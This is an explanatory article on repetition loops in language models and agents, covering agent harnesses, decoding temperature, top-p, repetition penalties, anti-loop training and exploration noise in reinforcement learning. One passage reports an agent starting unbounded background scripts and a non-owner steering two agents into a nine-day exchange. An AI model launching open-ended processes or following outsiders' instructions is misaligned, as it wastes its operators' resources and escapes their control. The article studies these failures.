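Ziomek and colleagues read 18 games each by Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, half of them lost, and found that in nearly all the games with loops, the models acknowledged that they were repeating themselves. In the game with Rojhuwas, Claude reached a page about the town of Beri that offered only two links, one to the fruit "Berry" and one to "Beri" itself. It clicked "Beri" twice, wrote that this seemed like a loop, and then clicked "Beri" a third time because it saw no promising alternative. It tried "Berry" next.

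In an easy game, Gemini 3 escaped a loop. It went from "Parthenon" to "Athens" at steps 9 and 15 with much the same reasoning. When it returned to "Parthenon" at step 26, it noted that Athens had led to loops, chose "Ephesus" instead, and reached the target in time.

Better individual choices may not be enough to stop an agent from repeating actions. Ziomek and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to pick the link closest to the target. Its success rate rose from 22.5% to 67.5% on easy games but stayed at zero on hard ones. The training rewarded each click separately, so the model never had to recover from its own wrong clicks.

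#### Newer models

The newest models in the benchmark are Gemini 3.1, which won 29% of the hard games, and Claude Opus 4.6, which won 16%. Both are well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Opus 4.6's score is not a real decline from Opus 4.5's 18%, because the difference is only two games.

An older comparison suggests that exact repetition has become less common. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, examined failed runs by agents based on different models. Repeating failed actions accounted for more than a third of 31 failures by an agent based on GPT-4, compared with 2 of 32 for the later reasoning model o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, compared with a quarter of GPT-4's. o1 may have failed on harder tasks, so the two samples are not directly comparable.

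In 2026, agents still often persisted without making progress. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a test with unreliable tools, agents kept calling tools heavily after the first error without recovering in 48.6% of failed runs. Another 26.7% of failed runs ended too early. The first figure includes agents that tried something different each time, so it isn't a loop rate.

### Loops in the surrounding program

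Sometimes the harness causes the loop. If its code keeps calling the model until some condition holds, with no limit on the number of calls, the agent can run indefinitely even if the model never repeats itself. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) called this an infinite agentic loop and searched for it in 6,549 publicly available Python agent projects.

Their tool, IAL-Scan, examines code without running it:

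1. It translates each project into a common description of its loops, model calls, tool calls, stored messages and limits. This is necessary because many agent frameworks create loops through settings or links between components, with no visible loop in the code.

2. It connects these elements in a graph and looks for cycles that can repeatedly call a model or tool, or keep adding to the stored messages.

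3. It checks whether a fixed limit covers the whole cycle. A limit on an inner agent doesn't count if an outer loop can keep restarting that agent.

The search produced 340 candidate loops. GPT-5.5, a language model, cut them to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 by reading the code. The 68 loops were in 47 projects, or 0.7% of those examined. The true number is somewhat higher, because the researchers later found seven loops the tool missed. They didn't run the agents, so the study shows where a loop could continue without limit but not how often one does.

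All 68 cases lacked an effective limit. The most common types were retries after an error (17 cases), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between several agents (14). In 26 cases, whether the loop ended depended on the model's output. One example is a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returns an empty reply, the program adds a message asking for "a real output" and calls the model again. The program doesn't limit retries, and each retry makes the transcript longer.

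#### Why temperature can't replace a limit

Suppose a program repeats a call until the model gives a valid reply, and each reply is valid with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the program is still running after n calls is

(1 − p)^n.

If p, the chance that a call stops the program, is 0.01, the program needs 100 calls on average and has a 37% chance of still running after 100 calls. Raising the temperature might increase p to 0.05, lowering the average to 20 calls. It could also reduce p, because a valid reply often has to follow an exact format and a higher temperature makes formatting mistakes more likely. In either case, no number of calls guarantees that the program will stop.

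Some loops can't end at any temperature. If a tool is offline, or a bug makes the program reject even correct replies, p is zero whatever the model writes. The assumption of independence can also fail. If every failed attempt stays in the transcript and makes the next one more likely to fail, p falls over time. The program may then have a substantial chance of never stopping even though p is never zero, as with the escape probability that halves on every pass.

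A limit of ten retries ends all of these loops and caps the computation they waste. It doesn't solve the task, just as the 30-click limit in the Wikipedia game doesn't lead to the target.

### Agents that keep each other going

Two agents can also form a loop, because each agent's message gives the other a reason to reply. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such loops in a two-week experiment. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual machine and had an email account and access to the chat platform Discord. The two agents in the main looping tests, Ash and Flux, used the model Kimi K2.5.

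The researchers made four attempts:

- They asked Ash to check for recently changed files until nothing had changed. It checked for about three minutes, concluded that the files were stable and stopped.

- They asked it to write the time of its last check into a file and also monitor that file, so that each check would change what it was checking. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.

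- They asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself, but sorted out the confusion after about six minutes and ended the conversation.

- They told both agents to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

The nine-day exchange used only sixty thousand tokens, about the length of two of the longest responses in the AIME experiments by Pipis and colleagues. The agents went on to design a protocol for coordinating with each other, so they weren't just repeating themselves. They were following an instruction with no end point, like the programs without a limit on retries. The greater concern is that someone other than the agents' owner gave the instruction, and could presumably have chosen one that used more tokens.

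Ash and Flux could draw on earlier messages to find something new to discuss, but models that pass along only the latest text have less to build on. In the rephrasing experiments by Geng and colleagues, greedy decoding can settle into a cycle that excludes the original sentence. Llama-3.1-8B changed "We begin with a prologue" to "The story commences with a prologue", then to "The narrative begins with a prologue", and from then on alternated between the last two, giving a lead-in of one sentence and a period of 2.

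Even with sampling, the sequences often returned to the same sentences. Over 500 rounds at temperature 0.7, GPT-4o-mini produced between 104 and 163 different sentences on average, depending on the source of the original. But Geng and colleagues fitted a Markov chain to the first half of each sequence and estimated that the model would produce one of about ten core sentences 62 to 74% of the time. This estimate is rough because the sentence frequencies had not stabilized even after 500 rounds.

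Some sentences still recurred when two different models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash, took turns rephrasing each other's output. Repetition was harder to notice in longer texts, because GPT-4o-mini rarely reproduced a whole paragraph within 50 rounds, even though it often repeated individual sentences.

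## What sampling temperature repairs and what it leaves

The usual remedy for loops in language models is a higher temperature, which makes unlikely outputs more probable, including those that would end the loop. This works well when the model's probabilities are only slightly wrong, but much less well when each repetition makes another more likely or when the model never learned the step it needs. A high temperature also makes nonsense more likely.

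### How temperature changes the time to escape

Suppose that at the end of each pass through a loop, a model repeats with probability 0.9 and leaves with probability 0.1 at T = 1. Dividing the scores by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. The odds of repeating are 9 to 1 at T = 1, so they are 9^(1/T) to 1 at temperature T, and the average number of passes is

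1 + 9^(1/T).

| Temperature | Escape probability | Average passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | unlimited |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 82 |
| 1 | 10% | 10 |
| 1.5 | 19% | 5.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 4 |

Raising the temperature helps most when it is low. Going from 0.5 to 1 reduces the average number of passes by 72, while going from 1 to 2 reduces it by only six. No temperature brings the average below two, because raising the temperature can at best make the two options equally likely.

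This calculation assumes that every pass is equally hard to leave. In the earlier example of self-reinforcement, where the escape probability started at 0.1 and halved on every pass, about 81% of runs never left. In general, if e(n) is the escape probability on pass n, the probability of never leaving is

(1 − e(1)) × (1 − e(2)) × (1 − e(3)) × …

If no e(n) equals 1, this product is zero exactly when the sum e(1) + e(2) + e(3) + … is infinite. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* proves this condition for language models that sample from all tokens at any temperature above zero. An infinite sum forces the product to zero because 1 − e is never more than exp(−e). The converse uses the fact that the chance of ever leaving can't exceed the sum of the escape probabilities. In the halving example the sum is 0.2, so at least 80% of runs stay in the loop forever.

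A higher temperature still doesn't guarantee escape. At T = 2, the escape probabilities in the halving example start at 0.25 and eventually shrink by about 29% per pass instead of 50%. Their sum is still finite, and about 36% of runs never leave the loop.

A run can also be certain to escape a loop but take too long for the escape to matter. If the escape probability on pass n is 0.1/n, the probabilities sum to infinity, so every run escapes eventually. But about 47% of runs are still in the loop after 1,000 passes, and about 23% after a million.

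A real model's chance of escaping a loop stops changing once the loop fills the whole context window, because the model then receives the same text on every pass. By then the chance may be tiny. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* measures the odds of continuing the loop in 11 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, by feeding them text that repeats up to 200 times. After 200 repetitions, the median chance of a token breaking the pattern was about 1 in 400 in Llama-3.2-3B and about 1 in 66 million in Gemma-2-9B. A model is more likely to escape at the token in each pass where the repetition is least certain.

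### Why temperature 0 is not fully deterministic

Greedy decoding should in theory always produce the same text from the same prompt, but it often doesn't, because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

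A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the model's calculations add numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. If two tokens have almost the same score, this difference can change which one ranks higher, and the model then continues from a different text. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. The first 102 tokens were identical in all 1,000 runs. At the next token, 992 runs continued one way and 8 another.

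Greedy decoding can be perfectly repeatable under controlled conditions. In *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, Hollows (2026) ran the small model gpt2-large through two different programs, and all 40,000 tokens matched.

Rounding differences are unlikely to end a loop, because they change which token is chosen only when two tokens are nearly tied, and repetition widens the lead of the token that continues the loop. In the problem with pairs of letters, the teacher's greedy continuations differed from run to run, but all five of the student's continuations still looped.

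### Small errors and hard steps

How much temperature helps depends on what is wrong with the model. Pipis and colleagues tested this in the star graph, where they could compare a trained network with a perfect learner at the same temperature. They used two versions of the graph, one for each of their learning mechanisms. In the first, every branch is an equally good guess, and in the second, the correct branch is hard to learn.

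| At T = 1 | Trained network | Perfect learner |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good branches, average length | 29.56 | 29.92 |
| Hard choice of branch, average length | 67.4 | 24.6 |

Sampling almost completely fixed the problem when the branches were equally good, a setting where the network's errors were small. At the positive temperatures tested, the share of walks that reached the goal rose from 44% to about 99%, and the number of visits to the most visited branch fell from 11.84 to about 2.1.

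With the hard choice, temperature removes most of the looping, but the network still picks branches at random. The training walks took the correct branch with probability 0.5, so a perfect learner needs two visits to the root on average to choose it. A network that can't tell the branches apart picks each with probability of about 0.14 and needs about seven visits. Its walks were 2.7 times as long as necessary, and only 72% reached the goal within the budget, compared with nearly all of the perfect learner's.

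In a variant where the training walks never tried a wrong branch, temperature helped even less. The network stopped bouncing between the start and the root, but at any positive temperature it reached the goal about 20% of the time, no better than guessing. It had learned from its training walks to return to the same branch after every restart. Sampling varied its first choice, but if that choice was wrong, the network rarely tried another branch.

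Raising the temperature is enough when the model would do well by following its own probabilities but greedy decoding prevents this. When the probabilities themselves are badly wrong, a higher temperature replaces an endless loop with a long search that often fails. Pipis and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real reasoning models. Loops largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but the OpenThinker3 students still wrote longer responses than their teacher. This fits the explanation, although a weaker model could also need more text for other reasons.

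### Loops that survive at temperature 1

Duan and colleagues ran their 700 looping-prone tasks at three temperatures. The table gives the share of responses with each type of loop.

| Model | Type of loop | T = 0.1 | T = 0.6 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | digits | 30.6% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| | statements | 61.4% | 44.9% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | digits | 33.4% | 26.4% | 18.0% |
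| | statements | 7.6% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| gpt-oss-20B | digits | 44.6% | 13.7% | 21.4% |
| | statements | 17.6% | 8.7% | 3.7% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | digits | 19.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| | statements | 33.4% | 13.4% | 9.0% |

Statement loops become much less common as temperature rises, but digit loops persist. In Phi-4-reasoning, digit loops become twice as common, possibly because at low temperature many of its responses get stuck in a statement loop before they reach the long calculation. Some of the remaining digit loops may be correct answers, like the square root that ends in 700 zeros.

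On ordinary mathematics problems, a temperature of 1 was nearly enough to prevent loops. Eight of the 12 reasoning models had no loops on AIME 2025, compared with two at T = 0.1, although each result comes from only 30 responses.

These settings differ in more than temperature. At T = 1, Duan and colleagues also used top-p, which discards unlikely tokens before sampling and can make a model deterministic even at a high temperature.

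### How top-p sampling closes the exit

Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, and removes the rest. This is meant to stop a rare, senseless token from derailing the text. But if the most probable token reaches the threshold by itself, it is the only one left, and the model always samples it.

*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* calls such a position locked. If every token in a loop is locked and stays that way, the model can never leave. In the tests with repeated text, top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 kept 71 to 100% of the passages locked throughout the last ten measured repetitions, depending on the model. Sampling from all tokens locked none. The tests measured how hard it is to leave a long loop, but not how often loops begin.

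The order in which a program applies temperature and top-p also matters. Some programs apply temperature first, so a low temperature makes locking easier. With two possible tokens and T = 0.7, a token needs an original probability of only about 0.82 to lock the position at a top-p threshold of 0.9. At T = 2, it needs about 0.99. Other programs, including the widely used llama.cpp, apply top-p first by default. A locked position then stays locked at every temperature, because only one token remains.

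The same researchers also had two models write structured text, such as tables and JSON, and counted how many of 360 responses looped until they reached the 3,000-token limit.

| Setting | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's default, T = 0.6 with top-p | 59 | 54 |
| T = 0.6, all tokens allowed | 53 | 40 |
| T = 1, all tokens allowed | 24 | 0 |

Removing top-p alone helped only moderately, because a very unlikely exit is rarely taken within 3,000 tokens. Raising the temperature to 1 as well ended all of Llama's loops of this kind, but the share of requested items it produced fell from 66% to 47% on average. Qwen3-4B's average rose from 34% to 40%.

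### What developers recommend

Most developers of open reasoning models tell users to avoid greedy decoding. Pipis and colleagues cite the pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which recommend a temperature high enough to prevent loops. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* gives the developers' settings for Qwen models as a temperature of 0.6, a top-p threshold of 0.95 and at most 20 candidate tokens. Llama's are similar. The table above shows that these settings don't prevent loops in structured text.

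Google advises developers to leave Gemini 3 at its default temperature of 1.0 and warns that lowering it can cause looping. OpenAI fixed the temperature of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, at 1, and when Anthropic introduced Claude's extended thinking mode in 2025, it didn't let users change the temperature in that mode. Both companies may have had reasons unrelated to loops, since a fixed setting also makes a model easier to test and support.

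Liquid AI gives nearly the opposite advice for LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, which it trained specifically to avoid loops. It recommends a temperature of 0.05, close to greedy decoding, and a mild repetition penalty of 1.05. A reasoning model therefore doesn't need much randomness if its training has removed most of the loops.

### When the temperature is too high

In the example with two options, more randomness always speeds up the escape, but a real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point. Suppose that repeating has a probability of 0.9, a useful exit has 0.0999, and 100,000 senseless tokens share the remaining 0.0001.

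| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 98.8% | 90.0% | 74.7% | 21.4% |
| Useful exit | 1.2% | 10.0% | 17.3% | 7.1% |
| Senseless token | 0.0% | 0.01% | 8.0% | 71.4% |

At T = 2 the model almost always leaves the loop quickly, but usually by writing nonsense. It is less likely to leave it in a useful way than at T = 1. Top-p sampling doesn't help if the program applies it after the temperature, because the probabilities are then so flat that reaching the top-p threshold means keeping most of the senseless tokens.

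Measurements on real models show the same effect. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, counted the tokens that top-p keeps at a threshold of 0.9. The median across ten models rose from 2 at T = 1 to about 90,000 at T = 2. They also tested coding agents based on Qwen3.5-9B on 100 programming problems from SWE-bench Verified. At T = 1, the agents solved about a third of the problems under every sampling rule. At T = 2 with top-p, they solved none because their commands turned into garbled text within a few turns.

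Raising the temperature can hurt performance well before it reaches 2. In a test with a longer limit of 500 steps, agents using top-p solved 46% of 50 problems at T = 1 and none at T = 1.5. On programming problems that required long reasoning but no agent, Qwen3.8-27B scored 61 to 64% at temperatures up to 1 and 51% with top-p at T = 1.3.

Other ways of removing unlikely tokens avoid this collapse. One of them, top-nσ, keeps only tokens whose scores lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest score. Changing the temperature scales the standard deviation and the distances between scores equally, so the same tokens remain at every temperature. With a limit of one standard deviation, the Qwen3.5-9B agents solved 51 of the 100 problems at T = 2.

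But the rule kept a median of one token per step. On at least half the steps, then, an agent running at temperature 2 had only one token to sample from, so its behavior was much closer to greedy decoding than the setting suggests. The rule protects the text from nonsense but probably does little to help a model escape a loop, where the next repetition is much more probable than any alternative.

Roush and colleagues tested a fix that has the same trade-off. The program removes unlikely tokens at T = 1, then applies the higher temperature only to those that remain. With several of the rules for removing tokens, the quality of the writing held up to T = 3. But when the steps run in this order, a locked position stays locked at every temperature. A program could instead raise the temperature only after it detects a loop.

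### Penalties for repetition

Temperature makes every unlikely token more likely, whether or not the model is repeating itself. A penalty is more selective, because it lowers the scores only of tokens that would repeat something:

- A **repetition penalty** divides the positive scores of all tokens that have already appeared by a number such as 1.1, and multiplies their negative scores by it.

- A **presence penalty** subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token that has appeared.

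- A **frequency penalty** subtracts an amount for each time the token has appeared.

- **N-gram blocking** forbids any sequence of a given length from occurring twice.

- **DRY**, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalizes a token only if it would continue a sequence that has already occurred, and the penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match.

*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. It measured how often a new token extended a copy of an earlier sequence at least four tokens long.

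| Method | Tokens that extend a copy |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| Random changes to the scores | 12.1% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% |
| DRY | 6.5% |
| N-gram blocking | 4.3% |

Random changes to the scores, made as often as DRY's but without regard to what had already occurred, had no measurable effect. DRY's benefit therefore comes from targeting the repetition rather than from disturbing the model. Larger random changes might have had an effect, so this result doesn't show that randomness never helps.

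#### Penalties that grow and penalties that stop

A presence penalty can fail for the same reason as a modest rise in temperature. It lowers the repeated token's score by a fixed amount, while self-reinforcement keeps raising it. With top-p at 0.9, a presence penalty of 1 raises the probability needed to lock a position from 0.9 to 0.961, and a penalty of 3 raises it to 0.9945. If repetition pushes the probability above that level, the model is stuck again. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, a presence penalty of 1 left at least 77% of the repeated passages locked in 10 of the 11 models.

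A frequency penalty grows as the loop repeats. At 0.5 per occurrence, it had unlocked every passage by the last ten repetitions. The largest lead measured would take about 75 repetitions to overcome, which is acceptable for a short phrase but uses many tokens for a long paragraph. Many programs count only the last 64 tokens, which limits the penalty. With that limit, most passages stayed locked in 10 of the 11 models.

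To protect formatting, DRY stops matching at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. Structured text is full of these characters, so a whole record can repeat many times without producing a match long enough for DRY to penalize. When the researchers put a colon after every six tokens, 61% of the locked passages stayed locked under DRY, compared with 0.2% when they put one after every eight.

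One method adds a term that grows with the number of times the same continuation has occurred. In 1,800 structured responses from five models, it produced no loops that reached the length limit, compared with 150 for DRY.

#### Text that has to repeat

All these penalties also discourage repetition that the task requires. In JSON, for example, every opening brace needs a closing one, and each new record uses the same field names as the last. Hollows had a 7-billion-parameter coding model write JSON for 200 real formats. Without a repetition penalty, 97% of the results were valid. A penalty of 1.1 reduced this to 95.5%. At 1.3, only 23% were valid, and most of those were nearly empty.

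The same penalty can also have different effects in different models, so a setting that works for one is only a rough guide for another. Adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change its probabilities, but it does change the effect of the penalty, which divides the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Suppose a repeated token scores 4 and a new one scores 3. A penalty of 1.3 lowers the repeated token's score to 3.08, so it still wins. If both scores start 5 higher, the penalty lowers 9 to 6.92, and the new token wins with 8. Hollows found that shifting the scores up or down by 5 changed 58 to 96% of the tokens that models chose under greedy decoding with this penalty.

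In a long calculation, a repetition penalty does little to favor one digit over another, because a model that writes one digit per token soon uses all ten and the penalty then applies to every possible next digit. This may be one reason Duan and colleagues found so many digit loops despite using a penalty of 1.1 throughout.

DRY handles formatting better but interferes with copying. When users asked a model to repeat text word for word, completion fell from above 90% to about 10%, according to *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*. The effect on reasoning is less clear. Weidmann and colleagues found no measurable loss with DRY on the mathematics test GSM8K in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* reports losses of 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on GSM8K and a harder test in smaller models. Some loss is plausible because derivations constantly reuse expressions.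 Replacing DRY's matching rule with the new counting term restored the accuracy, and only one of the 1,800 structured responses still looped to the limit.

#### Penalties and repeated actions

Neither temperature nor a repetition penalty seems to help much when an agent repeats actions. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on Qwen3-8B in CodeGym, where each task requires many tool calls. It counted a loop whenever an agent repeated a call with the same arguments and got the same result. Once the transcript exceeded 4,096 tokens, the harness replaced older parts of it with a summary.

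Loops occurred in 57.3% of tasks with the standard settings, 63.3% at a temperature of 0.7, and 65.7% with a repetition penalty of 1.2. With 300 tasks, these increases could be due to chance, but there is no sign that either change reduced looping. A sampling rule acts on individual tokens, most of which an agent has to reuse in any valid call. Whether a call is worth repeating depends on what it returned last time, which the sampling rule doesn't take into account.

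### Training against loops

The alternative is to change the probabilities the model learns, so that even greedy decoding doesn't loop. Pipis and colleagues did this in the star graph with equally good branches by changing the training walks. On the first visit to the root, each of the five branches still had probability 0.2. On later visits, they subtracted 0.1 from the probability of every branch the walk had already tried and divided the difference among the others.

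After one failed attempt, the tried branch has a probability of 0.1 and each of the others has 0.225. The network's errors were around 0.05, too small to close that gap, so the greedy choice is always a new branch. The trained network reached the goal in every greedy walk and never revisited a branch. It needs three attempts on average, compared with five for a perfect learner that samples from the original probabilities.

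This method requires training data that shows what to do after a failure. An older approach, unlikelihood training, works with ordinary text. Welleck and colleagues introduced it in 2020. Besides raising the probability of the correct next token, it penalizes the model for giving probability to tokens that have already appeared. In effect, it adds

−Σ log(1 − p(c))

to the training loss, where the sum runs over the earlier tokens c other than the correct one. The penalty is small when p(c) is small and grows without limit as p(c) approaches 1. It teaches the model what to avoid, but not which of the many other tokens to choose.

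Recent methods compare a repetition with a specific better alternative. For LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, Liquid AI generated six responses to each prompt, five by sampling and one by greedy decoding, and another language model picked the best. A response that contained a loop served as the bad example, even if the judging model had scored it higher than others. Early in the reinforcement learning that followed, Liquid AI also penalized repeated sequences directly. Its later method, which *Jais 3* also uses, narrows the comparison to the single token at which a loop begins.

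Chen and colleagues apply this principle to agents. In one CodeGym task, the agent had to count groups of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time because it hadn't marked that server as visited. It marked the server later. For the situation just before the repetition, the training method uses the repeated search as the bad example and the marking as the good one. Both examples come from the agent's own transcript, so nobody has to know the correct answer or whether the run succeeded.

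| Training | Model | Loops before | Loops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, then reinforcement learning (Liquid AI) | LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking | 14.98% | 0.36% |
| Single-token preferences (Liquid AI) | LFM2.5-2.6B, early version | 10.2% | 1.4% |
| Repeated and later actions (Chen and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B agent | 57.3% | 6.1% |
| Repeated and later actions (Chen and colleagues) | Qwen3-32B agent | 38.5% | 12.9% |

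The rates measure different things, so the table doesn't show which method is best. Chen and colleagues also tried penalizing the Qwen3-8B agent for each repeated action during reinforcement learning. This reduced the loop rate to 15.0%, so supplying a better action seems to help more than only penalizing repetition.

Fewer loops don't always mean more solved tasks. Training cut the Qwen3-8B agent's steps per task from 15 to 4.7, but its success rate barely changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. Before training, 85% of runs with loops had failed, compared with 68% of runs without them, probably mostly because hard tasks cause both loops and failures. Training mainly made this agent fail sooner, which still saves computation. The larger Qwen3-32B's success rate rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, perhaps because it was more likely to take a useful action once it stopped repeating itself.

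## Noise in actions and observations

Temperature makes a language model's choice of words random. Designers of game-playing and robotic agents randomize actions instead. One group of researchers made a language-model agent more successful by giving it false reports of what its actions had done. Random actions easily free an agent from a loop when one lucky step is enough, but independent noise on each step is almost useless when escape takes several lucky steps in a row.

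### Noise for learning and noise for running

Reinforcement learning usually needs some noise in training, because an agent that never tries an action can't learn what it does. Whether to keep the noise when the trained agent runs is a separate decision. Three kinds are common:

- **Epsilon-greedy.** With probability ε, the agent picks one of its actions uniformly at random. Otherwise it takes the action it rates highest.

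- **Sampling from the policy.** The agent follows its stochastic policy as trained, so it acts more randomly where the policy is undecided.

- **Sticky actions.** With a fixed probability, usually 0.25, the environment repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

Whether noise frees an agent from a loop depends as much on the kind of noise as on the amount. The agent with the false peak in its value estimates moved back and forth between cells 2 and 3, and one extra step to the right would have freed it. Under epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 and two actions, the agent takes that step on 5% of its visits to cell 3. Under sticky actions, it does so on 25% of visits, because it has always just moved right when it gets there and repeats its previous action 25% of the time. But sticky actions never free an agent that keeps walking into a wall, since repeating the previous action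 changes nothing.

An agent can sometimes learn without added noise, because learning itself keeps changing its behavior. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul et al., 2022) found that a single training update changed the preferred action of a deep Q-network (DQN) in about 10% of states. In many Atari games, the agent learned well with ε = 0. When it acted with a copy of the network refreshed only every 120,000 frames, still with ε = 0, its scores often collapsed. A deployed agent's network usually doesn't change, so successful training at ε = 0 doesn't show that the finished policy can do without noise.

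### Deeper traps

Suppose an agent has four actions and ε = 0.1. The random choice falls on a given non-greedy action with probability

p = 0.1/4 = 0.025,

so the agent takes that action once every 40 steps on average. Now suppose that escape requires k such steps in a row, and any other step returns the agent to the bottom of the trap. The average time to escape is

1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/p^k.

| Steps needed in a row | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 1 |
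|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 1,640 | 110 | 20 |
| 3 | 65,640 | 1,110 | 84 |
| 4 | 2,625,640 | 11,110 | 340 |

At ε = 0.1, each additional step of trap depth makes the escape take about 40 times as long. More noise shortens the escape, but the agent also makes more mistakes everywhere else. At ε = 0.1, 7.5% of all its actions are non-greedy, and it has only about a 1 in 2,400 chance of taking 100 steps without one. That is far too much noise for a task where any wrong step is fatal, but too little to escape a trap three steps deep.

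### Noise that lasts several steps

*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) keeps the random choice of action but has the agent repeat it for a random number of steps. The probability of n repetitions is proportional to 1/n², so most runs are short and a few are very long. About 24% last at least three steps. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the agent starts such a run with a given action at about one decision in 170, compared with one in 64,000 if it must choose that action at random three times in a row. The actual gain is smaller, because long runs in the wrong direction also take time.

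The method learned much faster than ordinary epsilon-greedy in four small tasks with rare rewards, including a 23 × 23 grid with a single reward on the far side. In 57 Atari games, it raised the median score of an agent called R2D2 from 16.4 to 17.8, on a scale where a random player scores 0 and a human 1. The average shortfall in games where the agent did worse than humans fell from 0.102 to 0.077. A more elaborate method, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, lowered the median to 11.1. These results show that persistent noise during training helps an agent find rewards, but not whether it frees a trained agent from loops.

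Repeating an action helps only if it keeps leading in a useful direction. Dabney and colleagues expect their action-repetition method to do worse than ordinary epsilon-greedy in a maze that turns every few steps or a grid full of mines. An agent could also spend thousands of steps running into a wall. In *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), drawing the number of repetitions from a fixed distribution proved ineffective in complex tasks, especially those where a robot has to touch objects. Choosing the number based on how unfamiliar the current state is worked better.

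### Why Atari tests add noise

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, and the standard software for testing agents on its games originally started every game in the same state. An agent could therefore get a high score by memorizing a sequence of button presses. Early tests of DQN kept ε, the probability of choosing a random action, at 0.05. *Stochastic Policies, Deterministic Minds* (Jang, Yang and Choi, 2025) describes this as a way to prevent cycles. Later tests often set ε to 0.

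*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) introduced sticky actions mainly to expose memorization. It compared DQN with the Brute, a program that records the sequences of actions it has tried and follows the best one so far.

| Game | Brute, no noise | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no noise | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
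| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Each agent was scored at the end of training, under the same conditions it trained in. The scores therefore show that DQN can learn to cope with sticky actions, but not how adding noise would affect an already trained agent. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for such experiments, turns sticky actions on by default. Its paper reports that they usually lower scores but preserve the ranking of the agents it compared.

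An earlier workshop study did add noise to finished agents. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, took one agent that had evolved in games without noise and another that had evolved with ε = 0.005, and ran both on 61 games. They tried three methods:

- Waiting for a random time of up to 499 frames at the start changed the memorizing agent's score in every game but one, but also hurt the other agent considerably.

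- Random actions sharply reduced the memorizing agent's scores even at ε = 0.005.

- Randomly repeating the last action hurt the memorizing agent just as much and had very little effect on the other.

The study ran each agent only once per game and setting, so it supports this broad ranking but not exact figures. A noisy version of an agent can outperform its deterministic version, which contradicts Hausknecht and Stone's conclusion that forced randomness necessarily makes a learning agent perform worse.

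### Trained agents with and without noise

Jang and colleagues used PPO, the algorithm also used in the Procgen comparisons, to train five agents on each of eight Atari games. They ran each agent for 100 episodes under 11 rules for choosing actions. The table gives average game scores for the deterministic rule and for sampling at four temperatures. Temperature affects action scores the same way it affects token scores.

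| Game | Deterministic | T = 0.1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,008 | 984 | 1,106 | 1,056 | 733 |
| Boxing | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 96.6 | 90.8 |
| Breakout | 154 | 198 | 242 | 205 | 96 |
| Enduro | 775 | 787 | 780 | 678 | 407 |
| Freeway | 21.4 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 20.3 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 22,803 | 31,318 | 19,290 | 13,740 | 8,113 |
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.8 | 14.6 |
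| Q*bert | 3,894 | 3,778 | 3,440 | 2,405 | 844 |

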